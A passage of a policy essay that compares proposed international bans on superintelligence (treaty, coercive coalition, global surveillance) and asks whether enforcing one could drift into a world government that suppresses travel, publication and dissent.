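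In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect few governments to reject a ban, because a leader who understood that superintelligence would kill him too would have no reason to build it. They think people who predict cheating are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They grant that some government might take that gamble, but think threats from a coalition of great powers would probably stop it. If threats failed, they would accept military force, even at the risk of war.

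Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on leaders being nearly certain of disaster. Yet Scher and colleagues, who share their fears, report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. A leader who trusted those experts might still be tempted to gamble on advanced AI, so the coalition would need its threats more often than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Nuclear weapons deter air strikes as well as invasions, so Russia and China would have to join willingly, and Design B would mostly coerce countries without them.

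The campaign group ControlAI also wants a prohibition with penalties for countries that don't join. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour propose an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that none has to disarm alone. It would rest on mutual verification and mention the right of self-defence against a country that pursued superintelligence. They suggest sanctions, tariffs or trade embargoes on countries that "automate too much of their economy" or build general-purpose AI into the command of their armed forces. To enforce this, outsiders would have to judge how a country runs its factories and offices, which is a much broader power than counting computers.

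ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote an earlier plan, *A Narrow Path*, which relied more on national institutions. According to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, the plan would ban the most powerful models for 20 years through independent national agencies, oversight of companies and an international treaty.

### Design C: policing everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the extreme case. It covers dangerous technology in general, including AI. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Someone would want to use one. Banning the materials would mean raids on private homes, rewards for informers and constant digital monitoring. Bostrom treats this as the optimistic outcome, and the pessimistic one is the collapse of law and order.

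Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly lead to the devastation of civilisation unless governments could stop nearly any individual from doing something that almost everyone opposes, or the world had a reliable way to make governments cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. He leaves open whether this is true, but he thinks that if it is, a general defence against weapons that anyone could make would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

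The best-known illustration of this is Bostrom's "freedom tag". According to Cherwell, Oxford University's student newspaper, each person would wear something like a necklace with cameras pointing in several directions. AI systems would examine the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom also told the head of the TED conferences that mass surveillance and global governance carried "massive risks".

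As defined here, Design C combines his two changes, so a single authority would watch and punish each person, with no other government in between. Either change could be made without the other. Two hundred governments could each make their own citizens wear the tags, and a fugitive from one of them might still find another willing to shelter him despite the tag. A world government could also exist without watching everybody.

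Bostrom prefers narrower measures where they would work. He suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a DNA-synthesis machine. Design A applies the same idea to AI by keeping the dangerous equipment in a few places, so there is no need to watch everyone else.

### Why a treaty might have to watch more and more

Design A can leave most people alone because training a leading model still takes thousands of expensive chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. Scher and colleagues think investigators could find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

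Training keeps getting cheaper, though. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. (Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty. He is not the Matthew Barnett who opposes a ban.) Leahy and Alfour write that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that training an equivalent now costs about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, including any savings from better chips.

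The draft treaty sets a limit of 16 chips. If research went on unrestricted, chip prices stayed the same and the computing needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, officials who wanted the same assurance would have to watch clusters worth roughly $167,000 after one year, $18,500 after three and $2,000, the price of a good home computer, after five. Reaching that last level would take six years at the GPT-2 rate and less than two at a factor of 60 a year.

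The ban on research is meant to prevent this. If people stop finding better methods, the limit can stay at 16 chips and the body can leave home computers alone. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable in any case. The body would restrict what several thousand specialists may study and publish so that it did not have to inspect what everyone owns. If the research ban worked less well, the body would have to watch more equipment.

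Barnett describes other changes that would push in the same direction. Engineers are learning to train one model across many sites, each of which could be small enough to escape monitoring. He suggests governments might respond by lowering the size limit, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, which would mean examining many people's data. AI chips are also spreading to more countries through smuggling and ordinary sales.

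Creating a dangerous model would be the hardest change to reverse. Training might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. If the body missed the training, it would have to monitor every machine that could run the model. Leahy and Alfour report that Anthropic, an American AI company, kept its model Claude Mythos from the public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems, and that unauthorised people got access to it anyway.

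Barnett sorts fifteen such developments by how easily governments could undo them. He thinks that five, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse. He advises tracking chips and keeping their manufacture concentrated now, while this is still fairly cheap and unobtrusive. An essay in Persuasion also argues for acting early, through an international prohibition, warning that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could be too small to monitor and within reach of terrorists.

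Falling costs create strong pressure to watch individuals but less pressure to form a world government. Each state could search its own citizens' computers, but other states would have to trust it to do so, because foreign inspectors can visit a few hundred data centres but not hundreds of millions of homes. Governments that did not trust one another would have to live with the uncertainty, give up the ban, or let outsiders police their citizens, as Design C requires.

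Governments may well give up the ban rather than keep extending surveillance. Barnett expects that limits based on computing power would probably become unworkable at some point if methods kept improving. Governments have accepted enforcement failures before, since four countries outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty have built nuclear weapons and still have them. But advocates of a ban on superintelligence believe a single failure could kill everyone. If they persuaded governments of this, the pressure to keep extending surveillance would be greater than it ever was with nuclear weapons.

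### The position in late 2026

In late 2026, none of the three designs was in force, and no agreement between governments came close to Design A. In September, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

That month the United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the first would take place by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quoted the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 10 November, a week before the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to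 share methods for testing models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. These arrangements include no limits on training, no counting of chips and no inspections. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new restrictions because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, considers an enforceable agreement politically impossible for the United States and China at present. In its view, the United States has no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its models and training methods. The MIRI draft would require that access, since developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data behind any training run above the lower limit. When Scher and colleagues published the draft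 in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still conceded that the political will for it did not exist.

Chatham House thinks serious international control may come only in response to a crisis. By then, training would probably be cheaper and chips more widespread, and a dangerous model might already be in circulation. A body founded then might need much more intrusive monitoring from the start than the MIRI draft proposes, and frightened governments would be more willing to allow it.

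## Which outside pressures would survive under such a body

Critics of a ban on advanced AI expect the monitoring to spread even if no crisis frightens governments into it. Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government and plausibly a global police state. He put the chance that governments would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10% and 50%.

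### From a ban to a world government

Matthew Barnett thinks a country that broke the ban might become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Governments have tried for years to close tax havens and failed because each haven profits from staying open, and the profit from advanced AI would be far larger. He concludes that independent states would not keep such a treaty for long and that only an authority above them could enforce it. Creating that authority might mean war with countries that refused to join.

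He then argues that falling costs would make enforcement intrusive. He estimates that 10^24 operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, could eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million, and the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive and hardware kept improving, prices would be back where they started in seven to ten years. Better training methods come from small experiments and published papers, so preventing new methods would mean suppressing "what is ordinarily considered free speech". He adds that the distrust might outlast the ban, as East Germany's political culture has outlasted the state.

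Matthew Barnett calls his conclusion uncertain. He agrees that a police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence showed that one was.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, similarly warned in the same online debate that the global governance needed to enforce a worldwide pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose referred readers to Matthew Barnett for the reasoning, so the two warnings rest largely on one argument. Belrose also thought a worldwide pause unlikely, and expected a partial one to drive researchers to countries that had not joined. Both objections are reasonable, but the first applies to a worldwide pause and the second to a partial one, which would not close off the world because researchers could still leave to do the forbidden work.

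Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, has given the best-known version of the claim in a series of lectures on the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ in Christian end-times belief. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in 2025 he called this figure "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and listed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom among those who argue for a world government for that purpose. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he presents AI regulation as a step towards a "one world government".

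Thiel describes his opponents unfairly. Yudkowsky wants a treaty among governments, and Bostrom, who described a system of global surveillance, has also warned of its dangers. Thiel also has money at stake, since Palantir sells AI software and his venture fund has invested in OpenAI. Tuddenham notes that, to Thiel's critics, his Antichrist looks a lot like the people who want to regulate his businesses. None of this refutes Thiel, but a column in Blaze Media, *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, raises a better objection, that a world tyrant would have little reason to halt technology that made him stronger. Caplan would answer that a regime without rivals can safely stagnate. But the proposed treaties would forbid one line of research and leave the rest of science alone.

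Matthew Barnett, Belrose and Thiel mostly make claims about how a worldwide tyranny would begin. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse address how long a global government might last. They suggest that the major powers might agree to stronger global governance to manage explosive technological change. "Without competition from other states", and with help from AI, the constitution of a global government might then last for an extremely long time.

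Their prediction concerns a world with advanced AI, and much of the durability they describe depends on it. Machines could serve as soldiers, police and officials whose loyalty never wavered, and a regime could store a copy of a loyal system and keep replacing its workforce from it. Dictators have fallen mostly to their own allies, and such machines would remove that danger. A world regime that enforced a ban on advanced AI and obeyed it would still need human generals and police chiefs, any of whom might turn on the ruler. Existing AI would help the regime watch people, but it could not fully replace the people who worked for it.

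The regime might not obey its own ban. The MIRI draft would gather the world's AI chips into registered buildings, so a ruler who seized those buildings could start making the machines he had forbidden to everyone else. But as long as the buildings are spread across dozens of countries, he would have to defeat those countries first.

### The reply, and how long a ban could stay narrow

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it on chemical weapons. It argues that restricting one more research programme would matter to the AI industry but would be "a drop in the bucket" for states that already regulate so much of life. It adds that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that the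 proposed ban would bind governments as well as companies. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop in ten years if chips and methods keep improving, and they want to stop that improvement before then.

International inspectors have visited civilian nuclear plants for about sixty years without governing anyone, which is good evidence that inspections alone do not produce tyranny. This precedent is weaker evidence about a ban whose supporters think one failure could kill everyone. The dispute with Matthew Barnett therefore depends on whether anyone could stop research on training methods without watching the whole population.

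Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks a large coalition could control chips well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building an AI that could end the world. Improvements in methods are harder to control. He cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a ban, but thinks any surveillance strict enough to rule out all such projects would be "extremely scary". He also doubts that a world government would be desirable even if it made AI much safer.

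If Carlsmith is right, Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about a short ban while Matthew Barnett is right about a long one. Suppose a treaty had Somin's hypothetical 1% chance each year of turning into a world government. The risk would be about 10% over ten years but 63% over a century. The yearly chance would probably rise as training got cheaper, so these figures may understate how much more dangerous a long ban is than a short one.

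Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their treaty's powers to track researchers and centralise AI infrastructure. They argue that letting companies build superintelligence is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling it. This argument is about how a tyranny might start, but it also affects whether anything would remain outside one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with an overwhelming lead in AI could become a world government in practice. A ban that kept several powers roughly level would prevent that, so a ban could either raise or lower the risk of a tyranny with nothing outside it.

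### What each design would leave outside

The table assumes that each design works as its supporters intend.

| Outside pressure | A: treaty among sovereign states | B: coalition that also compels outsiders | C: world government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a government's control | Remains | Remains, but visa bans trap some citizens of states that refuse | Gone, though people may move between provinces |
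| Leaving to do forbidden AI work | Only in states outside the treaty, which members deny chips | Gone | Gone |
| Defeat by another state | Remains, except in practice for large nuclear powers | Remains, and the coalition may also attack AI projects | Gone, though provinces may rebel |
| Seeing a freer country | Remains | Remains, but weaker where sanctions cut contact | Gone, apart from memory, books and differences between provinces |
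| Seeing a country that permits advanced AI | Gone if nearly every state joins | Gone | Gone |

Under Design A, the treaty removes the ability to escape one rule and to see what happens where that rule doesn't apply. Design B also weakens the wider pressures somewhat, mostly in countries that refuse. Only Design C produces the condition that Gibbon, Caplan and Somin describe.

### An editor and an AI researcher

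Suppose a newspaper editor in an autocracy that has signed a Design A treaty prints something about the president's family. She can fly to Canada before the police reach her and ask for asylum, as editors in her position do today. The treaty does not affect her case. Canada may turn her away, and her government may send agents after her, as governments already do. If she gets in, she can publish from Toronto, and people at home can still see that Canadians print what they like about their leaders.

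The other is a researcher looking for ways to train AI models with less computing. He can also move to Canada and criticise his president there, but Canada and every other member forbid his research, just as his own country does. He could try a country outside the treaty, but it would have poor access to AI chips, and members might sabotage or bomb any project that looked serious.

Some rules already apply to people almost wherever they live. Nearly every state has joined the convention that bans chemical weapons, so a chemist who wants to make nerve gas has almost nowhere to do it legally. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and makes foreign banks report their accounts. Thiel sees such rules as a warning, and Reason reports that he counts tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions among the features of an "Antichrist-like system". An American living in Lisbon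 has to give up American citizenship to escape the tax, but is otherwise largely free of the American government. A single rule that nobody can escape reduces freedom, and enough such rules would amount to a government that nobody could escape.

The researcher's rule would also be hard to judge from experience. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, and Germans who doubt that decision can look at France, which still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Under a worldwide ban on advanced AI, there would be no country where people could see whether it had brought cures, mass unemployment or disaster. If the ban were a mistake, the harm would mostly be that useful things were never invented.

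This makes the ban more likely to last. Matthew Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary ban by default, because he knows of no way to prove that a new AI system is safe. He points out that Germany's nuclear shutdown began as a three-month moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Belrose adds that researchers confined to weaker models would learn less about making stronger ones safe.

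Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that if any country built superintelligence, it would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to learn from the example. But if they are wrong, the ban would make their mistake harder to discover. Carlsmith would reduce this problem by letting safety research continue and by having a procedure for approving each further step once there was good evidence that it was safe. He thinks demanding formal proof would be a mistake, since waiting also has risks.

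Losing this one comparison would hardly lengthen a tyranny. Voters in a free member state could still elect a government that promised to repeal the ban, and a member could still withdraw on twelve months' notice. But while the editor is safe if one government out of 190 refuses to hand her over, the ban may fail if one refuses to enforce it. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The body would therefore have to make it nearly impossible for governments to refuse to enforce the ban, without making it harder for them to refuse on other subjects.

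### How a treaty could weaken the wider pressures

China already limits the movement of AI specialists, though no treaty requires it. Since earlier in 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips abroad. Rules in force since 15 September also let officials bar anyone who endangers "industrial or technological security" from leaving, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that officials could define such offences vaguely and change them easily.

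In 1975 the Soviet government refused to let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov travel to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize because, it said, he knew state secrets. It gave the same reason for refusing to let many Jewish applicants emigrate. An AI treaty would give every member government a new excuse to claim that someone knew too much to leave.

But rivalry was the motive in both the Soviet and the Chinese cases. China fears losing know-how to the United States. If both countries observed the ban and an engineer moved from Hangzhou to California, her new employer could lawfully use little of the restricted knowledge she brought. A treaty that nearly every country joined and obeyed might therefore lead to fewer travel limits than there are now, while one with many holdouts would probably lead to more.

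Limits on publishing algorithms could spread further than limits on travel. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but people may be able to send a training method by email. To stop them, officials would have to read private messages, and they could then look for dissent as well. A government could also accuse an exile of forbidden research to get them back. A foreign court can ask for evidence of a hidden data centre, but it would struggle to judge whether someone had discussed prohibited mathematics. Treaties against hijacking and torture are a partial safeguard because they let a country try a suspect itself instead of sending them home.

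The American record suggests that such limits tend to fail before they grow into general censorship. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. In the 1990s it restricted the export of strong encryption software as though it were a weapon. Programmers printed the code in a book and exported that, a graduate student sued, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of the rules. Countries without independent courts already censor what they like. But even in a free country, some of the evidence that the ban was unnecessary might be technical work the ban had made illegal to publish.

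The treaty could also give governments a reason to keep quiet about one another's abuses. Since the United States and China would each have a veto in the MIRI draft's council, either could block the council's work until the other stopped sheltering its exiles or criticising its prisons. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026) reports that Thiel fears a second Cold War could end in an unjust peace, accepted on any terms. Weeks before the Helsinki summit in 1975, President Ford avoided meeting the exiled Soviet novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn so as not to offend Moscow. After Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, Western leaders visited him in Libya and said less about how he ruled.

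The restraint did not last in either case. In 1988, months after signing a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, President Reagan met dissidents in Moscow. NATO bombed Qaddafi's forces in 2011. People also learn about life in freer countries mainly from visits, relatives and television, much less from presidents' speeches. A free country can stop supplying news even when no bargain requires it. In March 2025 the Trump administration moved to shut down most of Voice of America and end funding for Radio Free Asia, which broadcast to China and North Korea.

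Punishing countries that refuse to join could help their rulers stay in power. Denying these countries AI chips would make little difference to ordinary people, but Design B also includes visa bans and wider trade restrictions. Visits from the West seem to have encouraged protest in East Germany, so cutting off travel could protect a regime. Dursun Peksen and Cooper Drury found in 2010 that economic sanctions were generally followed by less democracy, though countries under sanctions are often in trouble already.

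The country that refuses might also be a democracy, for example one whose supreme court struck down the research ban as a violation of free speech. A coalition led partly by China could then end up isolating it. Supporters of a ban could reduce this danger by limiting penalties to AI chips and the machines that make them. That would be enough against most countries, which cannot make advanced chips themselves.

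Caplan thinks technological rivalry eventually exposes closed regimes. A ban would also weaken that pressure, because a totalitarian country could no longer fall far behind in AI. But free countries are far from certain to win an AI race, since China is one of the two leaders and loyal machines would be more useful to a dictator than to an elected government. Falling behind doesn't always bring down a regime either, as the Kims have stayed in power beside a much richer South Korea. Under a ban, countries would still compete in trade, medicine, energy and ordinary weapons.

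The most dangerous moment might come when governments lifted the ban. Carlsmith points out that within one country, a regulator can approve a product without making it, as aviation authorities do with airliners. That is much harder between rivals, because a country that showed international inspectors its methods would expect its adversary to learn them. The participants might solve this by building advanced AI together, and Scher and colleagues mention creating a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting restrictions. If that project built the world's only superintelligence, whoever controlled it would have no rival, as well as the loyal machines that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to be transparent, and giving their powers expiry dates.

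### Signs that a treaty was becoming a government

Most of these changes would be visible from outside.

| What to watch | Still a treaty | Becoming a world government |
|---|---|---|
| Who punishes individuals | National police and courts | The body's own officers and courts |
| What officials inspect | Registered chip clusters and several thousand specialists | Home computers and private messages |
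| Who needs permission to travel | A few specialists, for trips to non-members | Their families, former specialists, or anyone moving between members |
| What people may not publish | Methods of training AI | Arguments against the ban or the body |
| What happens to exiles | Members shelter one another's critics | Members return critics accused of forbidden research |
| How members punish a state that refuses | They stop selling it AI chips | They cut off travel and news, or replace its government |
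| How a state leaves | By giving notice | It can't |
| How the body's powers end | They expire unless members renew them | They continue by default |
| Who builds advanced AI | Nobody | The body |

Some of these signs can appear for other reasons. China's curbs on executives' families would already fit the right-hand column, though no AI-prevention body exists. One sign in one autocracy is therefore better evidence about that autocracy than about a treaty. It would be more worrying if several free member states began denying asylum to people accused of research offences, or if the body punished a state for giving notice to leave, because either would make refusal harder everywhere. Freedom House already records deportations and detentions of exiles, so it could probably detect a rise in cases based on AI charges.

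A full world government would also need enough force to overcome any state. Nobody could take nuclear weapons from the United States, China or Russia without their consent, so Design A is unlikely to turn into Design C by small administrative steps. It could more easily turn into a cartel of states led by the United States and China, since the MIRI draft lets those two amend the treaty by themselves. As long as the two remained rivals on everything except AI, a critic of the Chinese government could still hope for refuge in America, and perhaps a critic of the American government could hope for refuge in China. If they began returning each other's exiles, critics would have to rely on smaller countries. Thailand returned Uyghurs to China for fear of retaliation, and a government in its position would find it even harder to refuse if Washington made the same request.
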